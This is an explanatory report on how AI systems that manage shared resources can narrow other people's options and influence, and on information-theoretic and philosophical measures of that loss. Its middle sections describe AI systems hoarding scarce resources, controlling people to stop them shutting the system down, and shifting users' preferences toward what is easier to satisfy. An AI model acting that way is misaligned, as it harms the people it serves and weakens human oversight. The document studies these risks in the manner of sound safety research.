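# How an AI system's control over its environment can reduce other agents' freedom, and how to measure the loss

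## Options, influence and control: the concepts and one example

An AI system can manage something that several people share, such as a team's calendar, a building's doors and lifts, or the orders in a market. It may do this well and still leave some of them less able to act than before. Research on this effect draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by acting and receiving rewards), information theory and political philosophy. Much of the research concerns measurement, because "less able to act" can mean several things, and a measure of one may miss the others.

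*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that works for a manager. It keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and popular time slots, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, though nobody wanted that. The assistant needs no information about the colleagues' plans to have this effect, since it can treat their lost flexibility as part of its environment. The paper's other examples include a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way and a coding assistant whose infrastructure changes break other developers' workflows.

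Philosophers disagree about whether an unintended obstacle makes anyone unfree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), the economist Friedrich von Hayek counted only obstacles that other people create on purpose, while the libertarian Hillel Steiner counts the effects of anything other people do. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the case of a Metro passenger who boards early and unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat. He interferes with her plans but does her no injustice. Even if that is right, she has lost the option of sitting there, and one can measure that loss before deciding whom, if anyone, to blame. Losing one seat on one morning hardly matters, but an AI assistant that takes every good slot every week can cause a much larger loss, also without intending any harm.

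### Agents, policies and bits

An *agent* is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, whether a person or a program. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's *environment* as everything the agent interacts with, including other entities. So the scheduling assistant and a colleague who wants a meeting slot are each part of the other's environment.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment. A calendar with one morning slot and one afternoon slot, each free or taken, has four possible states. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. Suppose the colleague can either ask for the morning or ask for the afternoon. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose between these two actions, given her situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a function that takes the agent's internal state and returns an action. "Always ask for the morning"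 and "toss a coin" are both policies.

Actions do not always succeed, so the description also needs the probability of each outcome. Suppose both slots are free, and the assistant gives the colleague the slot she asks for with probability 0.9 and the other slot with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend on the assistant's policy, so if the assistant starts to behave differently, the same request has different results. Her *control*, the degree to which her actions determine what happens next, therefore depends on everyone else's policies as well as her own abilities.

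To put a number on control, many researchers borrow two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely slots have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes. Four equally likely slots have 2 bits. If one slot has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because an observer who bets on the likelier slot will usually be right. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

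*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. With A for the colleague's request and S for the slot she gets:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

If she asks for the morning and the afternoon equally often, an observer who does not know her request has 1 bit of uncertainty about which slot she gets. Once the observer learns the request, 0.47 bits remain. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between what she asks for and what she gets. An assistant that granted every request would raise it to 1 bit. If the assistant ignored her and tossed a coin, the mutual information would be zero, though she would still get the slot she asked for half the time.

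The mutual information depends on how the colleague behaves. If she always asks for the morning and the assistant always grants it, the slot is certain in advance and the mutual information is zero, even though she could have had the afternoon if she had asked. Researchers who want to count what she could have done take the largest value over all the ways she might choose. This maximum is called the channel capacity or, in this use, *empowerment*.

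Mutual information between an agent's actions and the outcomes can also be high when the actions have no influence. Suppose the assistant settles the slots overnight and posts a draft, and each morning the colleague reads it and requests whatever slot she already has. Her requests match the outcomes perfectly but don't cause them. Salge and colleagues therefore require a causal version of the measure, in which one sets the action from outside and checks whether the outcome changes with it. In this example, a coin flip could decide which slot the colleague requests. If the slots stay where the draft put them, her requests never had any influence and matched the outcomes only because she had read the draft.

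### Four losses that are easy to confuse

A person can have fewer options, less influence over which option occurs, a worse life, or a life that continues only with someone else's permission. These often happen together, and people don't usually distinguish them when they talk about "losing freedom".

The loss of options is the most familiar. An option is an outcome that an agent can bring about by its own choice, given how everyone else behaves. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors, open or shut. An open door counts even if the person never meant to use it. Yang and colleagues imagine two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The agent with the key can reach more states whether or not it ever leaves. Berlin argued that unused options must count, because if only the preferred option mattered, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.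 Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls this argument devastating.

According to Pettit, one person can interfere with another's option by removing it, replacing it with a more burdensome one, or misleading them about it. The assistant could remove a slot from the calendar, demand three paragraphs of justification from anyone who wants it, or display it as taken when it is free. A plain count of free slots would reflect only the removal.

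Influence is harder to see from the outside. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain accessible only because other agents or outside forces bring it about. If an assistant reshuffles everyone's meetings each night, the colleague still gets mornings and afternoons, perhaps in the same proportions as before, but her requests no longer affect which she gets. Strictly, a slot she gets by luck is no longer one of her options, since she cannot bring it about. But anyone who listed the outcomes that still occur would find none missing and might conclude that she had lost nothing.

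A person can suffer either loss without being worse off. Options do tend to be useful on average. Salge and colleagues expect most people to say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is useful to be prepared. But an assistant that ignores the colleague's requests and always gives her the slot that suits her best leaves her better off than before, with no influence. A person who has every option available can also choose a bad one. The standard case in philosophy is the contented slave, who can satisfy all of her desires but whom hardly anyone would call free. A measure of well-being would rate her position highly, which is a good reason to keep such measures separate from measures of freedom.

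The last of the four, dependence on permission, can exist even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at his discretion. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control. He belongs to the *republican* school, which holds that such power removes freedom even if nobody uses it. The school takes its name from a tradition of thought that goes back to the Roman republic. Hamilton quotes Pettit's three-part definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

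The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with a slave who comes to understand his master's temper and keeps him pleased, and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, the slave becomes freer as his skill grows. Republicans find that absurd, because the master has as much power over him as before. But they do not object to every power to refuse someone. In another example from the entry, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse to return them tonight, however much she pleads. He does not dominate her, because he holds the keys on her terms and must answer to her for what he does with them.

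Critics of the republican view reply that unused power matters because it makes interference more likely, and that a probability can express this without a third idea of freedom. Republicans answer that in a society that lets husbands command their wives, a kind husband may be very unlikely to interfere, but his wife is still unfree. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for AI systems that people judge by their good behaviour so far.

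Software also makes it harder to say who the doorkeeper is. Hamilton reports Sparks and Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents. They also accept that an algorithm that decides on bank loans can transmit its creators' will when customers cannot challenge it. On that reading, the doorkeeper in an automated building would be the firm behind the software. Hamilton himself wants people to be able to hold both the algorithms and their developers to account.

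### One person, four rooms

A very small example lets us compare measures of options, influence and control on equal terms. A person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. The person has four actions, one for each door, moves exactly once, and can see which room they have entered. An AI system runs the building. Five versions of the hall differ only in what the system does or could do.

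| Case | What the AI system does | Chance of entering the chosen room | Chance of entering each other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Nothing; every action works | 1 | 0 |
| LOCKED | Has closed rooms 3 and 4 | 1 for rooms 1 and 2; the person cannot choose 3 or 4 | 0 |
| NOISY | Sometimes diverts the person to another room | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| OVERRIDDEN | Picks a room at random, whatever the person does | 0.25 | 0.25 |
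| PERMITTED | Nothing, but could stop the person at will | 1 | 0 |

In LOCKED, the two actions disappear together with the rooms they led to, so rooms 1 and 2 are the only outcomes left. Salge and colleagues describe a different rule in the maze that researchers first used to illustrate empowerment, where an agent that moves against a wall stays where it is. Under that rule, a person who tried a locked door would stay in the hall, which would be a third outcome. The choice of rule therefore changes the score on any measure that counts distinguishable outcomes.

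OPEN is the reference case with which we compare the other situations to decide whether the person has lost anything. Real offices and markets seldom have such an obvious reference case.

LOCKED removes two of the four rooms but leaves the person full influence over which of the other two occurs. In OVERRIDDEN, all four rooms can still occur, but the person's choice makes no difference to which one does. Whether the person is freer in LOCKED or NOISY depends a good deal on which room they want. Someone who wants room 1 is certain to get it in LOCKED, while someone who wants room 3 has no chance of getting it there. In NOISY, each has a 0.7 chance. Any measure that ranks these two cases therefore implies a judgment about which wants count and how heavily, even if wants don't appear in its formula.

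None of the cases means that the person is worse off, because the rooms have no assigned values yet. LOCKED protects the person if rooms 3 and 4 are on fire, but traps the person if the only way out of the building is through room 3. The system has closed two doors in both versions, so a measure that ignores what is behind the doors will give both versions the same score.

PERMITTED has the same probabilities as OPEN in every entry, so any formula that takes only these probabilities as input must score the two cases alike. Those who explain the harm of unused power by the risk of interference can fairly object that the example is artificial, since a real system with the power to stop people would sometimes use it, which would change the probabilities. A republican would reply that the zero probability of interference is deliberate, because it leaves the system's power as the only difference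 between the two halls. To register that power, a measure must include information about what the system could do as well as what it does.

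## How a capable system narrows what others can do

The five halls show what a person can lose, but not how an AI system might cause the loss. It might take something the person needs, undo whatever they do, physically restrain them, change what they want, or become so useful that they can no longer manage without it. Hardly any of this requires malice. Some of it requires a system far more capable than people, but some requires only a large number of ordinary systems.

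### Taking what is scarce

Suppose a company has 100 meeting-room slots a week, and 50 of its employees have scheduling assistants. Each assistant holds two slots in case its owner needs a meeting. Together the assistants hold every slot, so employees without one cannot book a room, even though the rooms may be empty half the week. An engineer who tested one assistant by itself would find nothing wrong, because it holds only 2 percent of the slots.

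One agent can gain without others losing. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If a researcher cures cancer, she gains power-to from the money she earns, and her patients gain it from better health. A new mining technology can likewise leave everyone with more metal. Others lose when a resource is limited or is easier to steal than to produce.

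Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain power and asks what would follow. (Whether they will seek it is a separate argument, covered later.) For resources, his answer depends on how broad a system's goals are. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal, such as advising within the next minute on whether to make one particular trade, needs few resources. A system with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible at any time and by any means, would never have enough. If it were also capable enough to seize nearly everything, people could end up without the means to live decently, even though its goal had nothing to do with them.

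Bales adds in a footnote that many systems that each consume little could together have the same effect, as locusts strip a field. The scheduling assistants are an example. So this route requires either one very capable system with an unbounded goal or many ordinary systems drawing on the same supply, and the ordinary systems already seem easy to build.

### Undoing what others do

A controller is a device that measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a target. Anything that pushes the quantity away from the target is a *disturbance*, and a good controller cancels disturbances quickly. If the push comes from a person, a better controller leaves that person with less influence over the quantity.

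Take an office at 20 °C. The occupant can open a window, which would lower the temperature to 18, switch on a fan heater, which would raise it to 22, or do nothing. If the occupant does each equally often, the mutual information between action and temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Now install a thermostat that runs both heating and cooling. Every ten minutes it reads the temperature and changes its output by half of the remaining gap:

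$$T_n = 20 + d + u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - T_n)$$

Here d is the effect of the occupant's action (−2, 0 or +2 degrees) and u is the thermostat's correction, which starts at zero. For simplicity, the room responds at once. When the occupant opens the window, the readings run 18, 19, 19.5, 19.75, and after an hour the room is 0.03 degrees below target. With the fan heater, they run 22, 21, 20.5 and keep falling toward the target. If the occupant cannot feel a difference of less than one degree, then within twenty minutes the room feels the same whatever the occupant did, and the mutual information between action and perceived temperature is zero.

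It was also zero in OVERRIDDEN, but here a simple list of outcomes would show the loss, because only one temperature still occurs. The figure also depends on when we measure it, and is still 1.58 bits just after the occupant acts. The occupant still determines other things, such as the draught and the heating bill.

The thermostat has no intentions and needs no information about the occupant. A single simple thermostat can stop the occupant from cooling the room by opening a window, provided its heating is strong enough. If the heating could offset only one degree, opening the window would still bring the room down to 19. An AI system that steadies a price or a team's workload could similarly take away the influence of anyone whose actions would otherwise change it.

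Better control can also give the occupant more influence. Suppose the occupant gets a dial with five settings, from 18 to 22 degrees, and the thermostat reliably delivers each one. The occupant can now choose among five temperatures in any weather, which gives them up to 2.32 bits of influence, more than they had without a thermostat. They gain this influence from the same machine, with the same accuracy, because they now set the target.

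### Holding people back

A care robot whose only task is to prevent falls could do its job perfectly by blocking the side of the bed, because a patient who never stands up never falls. The patient would lose the option of walking to the window at some risk. This is an example of LOCKED with a medical justification. It can happen even when the designers mean well, and the robot needs little more than the strength to stay in place. This report later discusses simulated assistants that block or freeze a bystander.

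Restraining a whole population would take far more ability, and a system's motive for doing so is less obvious. Bales gives two reasons. Control over people would let the system use their labour, and it would stop them from shutting the system down or building a rival. Both reasons assume that people are still useful or dangerous to the system. A weak system could not control them, and an extremely capable one might not benefit from their labour or be threatened by them. Only a system in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have both the means and the motive. If capabilities grow gradually, some system will probably pass through that zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system capable of controlling humanity might already have no need to.

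Even inside the zone, force may be a poor choice. Countries often benefit from one another's labour through trade rather than conquest, because war harms even the winner. If an AI system attacked people, they could retaliate with their own AI systems or ally with its rivals. Bales grants that a system could use economic pressure and manipulation to gain power over people without violence. Still, the option of trade makes the argument that AI would disempower people longer and less certain.

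He also distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. *Domination* means AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means they can no longer build good lives for themselves. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation. A system that only wanted to prevent interference might deny people a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and leave their daily lives alone. People might also flourish on Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy without consulting them, in which case humanity would be disenfranchised on an enormous scale but not incapacitated.

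Bales thinks domination through unused power, as in PERMITTED, would follow fairly directly if AI systems controlled armies and economies and had no concern for human interests. Radical disempowerment in the other senses requires much more. At least some systems would need broad goals that people could not correct and a large advantage in ability, and they would have to gain power in ways that deprived others. He considers the case relatively strong if all that holds, but he finds the evidence for it speculative, and his own guess is that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

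However, his analysis concerns systems that actively seize power. He sets aside interactions among many systems more than once, because they would need a separate paper. Doubts about the Goldilocks zone therefore do not reassure the employee who cannot book a room.

### Changing what people want

A system can also leave all of people's options available but change which ones they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, use this argument against *intent alignment*, the standard under which an AI system is safe if it does what its user intends. They argue that a system can meet this standard perfectly and still reduce the user's control over the future, because interacting with the system partly shapes what the user intends.

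On this account, an intent-aligned system chooses the actions it predicts the user will approve of. It can earn approval by serving the user's existing wishes better, or by shifting those wishes towards things that are easier to provide. A person with few and predictable wishes is easier to please, so unless the objective includes a penalty for shifting the user's wishes, nothing discourages the system from doing so.

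The user may not notice that someone else planted their goal. On one theory in neuroscience, the brain compares the predicted result of an action with the observed result, and a match produces the feeling of being in control. Because this comparison doesn't take into account where the goal came from, an action that serves a planted goal can still go as predicted and feel entirely voluntary.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with three small simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions with rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, which succeed 100, 25, 10 and 1 percent of the time, so each action's average reward is 1. An AI system watches and estimates each action's value, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it rated the four actions best 23, 28, 31 and 18 percent of the time. These differences are due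 to luck. For example, one success with the last action raises its estimate by about 10, and it takes about 22 failures to bring the estimate back below 1. The person loses nothing in this simulation because the system only watches.

The second simulation has no AI system, and the value of each action to the person drifts at random, as tastes do in ordinary life. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often.

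The third adds an AI system that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation also raises that action's value slightly, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Eventually the person chooses a single action almost exclusively. Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing the same way, while random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, the typical net movement is about 100. A steady push of 0.005 adds up to 50 over the same period and keeps growing in proportion to time, while the random part grows only with the square root of time. The person also collects more reward than without the AI system, so a measure of how well the person's wants are satisfied would show an improvement.

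How much this proves depends on the link between recommendations and tastes, which Mitelut and colleagues built into the model by hand. Their system did not discover that changing people is a good strategy. The model also leaves out boredom and friends with other suggestions. It shows that a weak but persistent influence can narrow someone's choices if nothing counteracts it, but it gives little support to their much stronger claim that AI systems will necessarily converge on changing human intent. When the system knew only the person's starting values and never updated them, the narrowing was milder but still happened. This suggests that steady pressure causes much of the narrowing, whether or not the system tracks the person's changing tastes.

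By Berlin's count of doors, the simulated person has lost nothing, because all four actions remain available throughout. But the mutual information between the person's actual choices and the outcomes has fallen almost to zero, as it does for the colleague who always asks for the morning. Neither measure records how the person's tastes changed, which is surely what most people would want to know. Changing someone's mind is not wrong in itself, and Mitelut and colleagues describe openness to persuasion as a feature of human evolution.

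A defender of intent alignment could reply that most users intend to stay in control, so a system that ignored this would not be aligned with their intent. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that users cannot judge effects too complex for them to foresee, and that a system trained on users' judgments will have the same limitation. This is a good objection to systems that pursue approval, but it is weaker against a system that pursues what the user would accept after understanding the consequences, though nobody has a reliable way to build one.

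Their own remedy is to score the person's future goals separately from the task:

$$K'(F_t,a)=\sum_i U_i(a)\,f(g_{i,t+1})$$

F is the current total value of the person's goals, and f(g) is the value of one goal, including the person's ability to achieve it. The factor U is 1 if action a leaves that goal at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor ζ if it does not. The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another, but it has no effect on a complete loss because it multiplies the goal's remaining value, which is zero. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other. The action scores 12 and leaving both goals alone scores 10, so the formula favors the action whatever the size of ζ. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would work better. With a multiple of 2, the action would score 12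 − 2 × 5 = 2.

In the simulation, Mitelut and colleagues used a simpler method, a hard limit on how far the system could shift the value of any action. This kept the person's choices more varied, a result they call trivial. They also concede that a full calculation for everyone affected may be impossible, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting checklist.

At least in the model, a single system can narrow others' options in this way without any bad intent. Real people hear from many sources, so a real system would need their trust or unusual powers of persuasion to have the same effect. Data from actual conversations, discussed later, bear on whether this happens.

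### Losing the skill or the standing to act

Suppose a programmer lets an AI system write all her code for two years. She may well accomplish more than before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post, warns that figures for AI use don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones, and gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code. Testing what happens when the programmer disagrees with the system would be more informative. She is still directing a powerful tool if she can recognise bad code and replace it. If she can no longer tell good code from bad, she still approves code as often as before, but her approval no longer affects the result.

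A programmer can also lose influence over decisions while keeping her skill. She might spot an error, but the firm has let the rest of her team go and won't delay a release on one person's word. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this can happen across institutions when people hand over important decisions because automated systems appear more capable or reliable. People can keep their formal authority after they have lost effective influence. The loss is permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore that influence. One programmer can retrain in months, while a profession that has stopped training beginners might need a generation to recover.

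People give up a skill and depend on an AI system only if the system does the work well enough to be worth relying on. This requires no bad intent, and it can happen with a single assistant and a single user. But a profession or a government loses its standing only if a great many people choose to rely on AI because it is convenient.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also had to respond to people because they could not function without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will cooperate.

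If AI replaces human labour and thought, a government depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a tenth of the workforce goes on strike. The strike puts up to 8 percent of revenue at risk, so ministers will want to negotiate. If AI-run businesses later supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages supply only 10 percent, the same strike puts up to 1 percent at risk. People still have the right to vote and to strike, but striking gives them much less influence over the government.

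Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen those in others. An economy that needs few workers gives a state less reason to educate people, which makes them less useful to the economy. AI systems could eventually outcompete people for land and energy. All this could happen without anyone planning it, through ordinary decisions to use the cheaper or better option. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no fixed level of competence. The argument assumes that AI can do most of the work that gives people leverage, which is a high requirement even if no single system meets it.

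Bales expects a very capable AI system to have little motive to control people whose labour it doesn't need, though he notes that it would also have one less reason to avoid harming them. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, argue that being unneeded makes people easy to neglect. The two views are compatible, because Bales is discussing a motive for coercion, and people can lose influence without anyone coercing them.

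The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are wealthy and spend heavily on their citizens, so they are better evidence that a state can keep people comfortable while giving them little say. Norway fits the parallel less well, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that predate the new income can apparently survive it, though Norway still needs its workers.

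One reply is that somebody will always stay in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain concretely how a small ruling group would lose power to AI systems that do what it wants. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment being solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The disagreement is about whether competition would put leaders who keep humans in control at such a disadvantage that they would give up that control against their own interests. Even if the essay is right, almost everyone outside the ruling group loses influence, so the reply matters more for humanity as a whole than for most people.

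Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the scenario in which a society loses its power without resisting. He argues that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different approaches, which makes a global and permanent loss less likely. These are good reasons to doubt any single forecast. But Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance is strongest before AI can do their work.

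Taxation has a similar timing problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for businesses run by AI systems, responds to concerns about disempowerment by noting that governments can tax these businesses' assets and redistribute the proceeds. It relies on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment. Both responses depend on a government that still has reasons to act for its citizens, so *Position* calls for introducing the tax before those reasons disappear. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that *corrigible* AI systems, which accept correction, would solve the problem. Such systems would at least keep it possible to reverse the disempowerment, but someone with authority over them would still have to want to do so.

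Matthew Barnett questions whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost relative power in the industrial revolution without most people regretting it. The comparison shows that people can live well with a smaller share of power. But the aristocrats could still work, vote and own property in the society that replaced theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people whose work nobody needs and whose votes carry less and less weight, and it is unclear what would protect them if their interests got in the way.

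## How philosophers and economists measure freedom

To measure how much freedom someone loses when a door closes or an assistant keeps a meeting room to itself, we need a rule for comparing sets of options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible *axioms*, or conditions that such a rule should meet. They proved that the only rule satisfying all three is to rank the sets by how many options they contain.

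### Counting the options

Economists call a set of options from which a person can pick one an *opportunity set*, or menu. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, summarises the three axioms:

- *No choice.* Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- *Monotonicity.* Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
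- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they rank.

The four rooms in the hall show why these axioms lead to counting. By the no-choice axiom, {1} and {3} offer equal freedom. Adding room 2 to both keeps them equal, so {1, 2} equals {2, 3}. Likewise, {2} equals {4}, and adding room 3 to both makes {2, 3} equal to {3, 4}. Repeating these steps shows that all pairs of rooms offer equal freedom. By monotonicity, {1, 2} offers more freedom than {2}, and adding room 3 to both keeps that order, so {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3}. Any three rooms therefore offer more freedom than any two. The same reasoning works for menus of any size and uses no information about what is in the rooms.

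Van Hees says that Pattanaik and Xu themselves saw this as a kind of impossibility theorem. They thought the counting rule was so naive that at least one of the axioms had to be wrong, however reasonable each one looked. In their example, one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, so by the no-choice axiom they are equally free. If each can now also travel in a red car, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free, but a train and a red car surely offer more choice than a blue car and a red one.

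Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, but Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem mainly to the no-choice axiom. He weakens independence so that adding the same option to two menus cannot reverse their order but can make them equal, and he weakens monotonicity so that a second option need not add freedom. The only rules that then satisfy the axioms are counting options, counting them up to some ceiling, and treating all menus as equal. None of these rules distinguishes a train from a car, because the no-choice axiom ranks all single-option menus equally.

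In the hall, OPEN and PERMITTED each score 4, and LOCKED scores 2. NOISY has no obvious score. Foster notes Walter Bossert's point that the theorem assumes people completely control which option they get. NOISY and OVERRIDDEN both score 4 if we count every room the person might end up in, and both score 0 if we count only rooms the person can be sure of reaching. We could also treat each door as a lottery over rooms and count the different lotteries. NOISY then scores 4, because each door favours a different room, and OVERRIDDEN scores 1, because all four doors give the same lottery. This seems the most sensible of these counts, but NOISY would still score 4 if choosing a door raised the chance of its room only from 25 to 26 percent.

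The philosopher Nicolas Côté avoids this problem by letting an option belong to a menu to some degree. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) explains that each option gets a grade from 0 to 1, equal to the chance that the person succeeds in choosing it if they intend to. The size of the menu is the sum of the grades. In Côté's example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on job applications, logic problems, essays or drinks with friends. Regina reliably does what she decides to do, while Willy nearly always gives in to temptation. Simply counting the options gives each of them a score of 4, but if Willy has a 0.2 chance of sticking to each kind of work and is certain to manage the drinks, his graded score is 1.6. Grades could also reflect differences in money or other resources.

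On this measure NOISY scores 2.8 and OVERRIDDEN scores 1. In OVERRIDDEN the person's choice has no effect on the outcome, so the grades are just the probabilities of the outcomes, which always add up to 1. A person in a corridor with only one door also scores 1. A score of 1 therefore means having no choice, and the graded count is consistent with the spirit of the no-choice axiom.

### Which options matter

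One can measure the variety of options instead of their number. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, builds on a method by the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, in which someone lists the attributes that matter and gives each a value. A menu's score is the total value of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose going by rail and going by road are worth 1 each, every colour is worth 0.1, and the train is green. The blue car and the red car together score 1.2, and the train and the red car score 2.2. Each vehicle alone scores 1.1, so the no-choice axiom still holds in this example, and adding a second car still raises the score slightly. Only independence fails, because the red car adds less to a menu that already includes a car.

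The same method would distinguish different versions of LOCKED. If rooms 1 and 2 are identical offices, room 3 is a kitchen and room 4 is the exit, then closing rooms 3 and 4 leaves two identical offices, while closing rooms 2 and 3 leaves an office and the exit.

Using a distance between options avoids the need for someone to choose attribute values. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposed ranking menus by the range they cover. Van Hees objects that a society that allowed only the most extreme opinions on the left and right would then have as much freedom of speech as one that also allowed the opinions in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted that result, but I doubt many people with moderate opinions would, since the first society would forbid them to express those opinions.

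Van Hees tried to repair independence by using distances between options. In his version, if two menus offer equal freedom, adding the same new option to both adds more freedom to the menu from which it differs more. If one menu offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option differs from it at least as much as from the other menu. He first measured how much a new option differs from a menu by its distance to the nearest option on that menu, but this leads to a contradiction with just four holidays lasting one, two, three and four weeks.

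The menus {1} and {4} are equal by the no-choice axiom. A three-week holiday differs more from one week than from four, so adding it to both menus puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. If we then add a two-week holiday, {1, 2, 3} stays ahead of {2, 3, 4}, because two weeks is one week from the nearest option on either menu. But if we add the two-week holiday first, {2, 4} is ahead of {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Measuring to the farthest option instead of the nearest leads to a similar contradiction.

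Another reason to want more options is that people don't know what they will want later. David Kreps modelled this preference for flexibility in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to use it as a measure of freedom. In Arrow's version, the value of a menu M is the expected value of the best option on it:

$$V(M)=\sum_{s} p_s \max_{x\in M} u_s(x)$$

Here s is a set of tastes the person might turn out to have, p is its probability, and u(x) is the value of option x to someone with those tastes. Suppose the person will want exactly one of the four rooms, each with probability 1/4, and getting it is worth 1. Then OPEN scores 1, NOISY 0.7, LOCKED 0.5 and OVERRIDDEN 0.25, which are the graded counts divided by four. If the probabilities are instead 45 percent each for rooms 1 and 2 and 5 percent each for the other two, LOCKED rises to 0.9 and overtakes NOISY, which stays at 0.7.

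Sher reports that ranking menus by diversity and ranking them by flexibility are mathematically equivalent, but ranking by diversity requires judging which attributes matter to a person's freedom, while ranking by flexibility requires knowing what people are likely to want. Sher's example is Ann, who is so loyal that she would never criticise the government. Her freedom to criticise it has no flexibility value, yet most people would object if the government took it away. Similarly, an AI system that first narrows what people want, as in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, could then remove the options nobody wants any more without lowering the flexibility score.

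Sher gives a menu both an instrumental value, based on what the person may want, and an intrinsic value, based on access to attributes that matter whether or not the person uses them. Under his conditions, the menu's overall value must be a weighted average of the two. The mathematics does not determine the weight, so someone still has to decide how much Ann's unused right should count.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, still count options, but only *essential* ones, whose removal would reduce freedom. An option might be essential because it is the best one on the menu according to at least one preference that a reasonable person could have. They compare two menus by combining them, finding the essential options in the combined menu and counting how many come from each. The resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose nobody would take any of three slow buses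 if a fast train were available, but some people would always prefer a bicycle and others a boat. The three buses then beat the bicycle and the boat by three to two, the bicycle and the boat beat the train by two to one, and the train beats the buses by one to zero.

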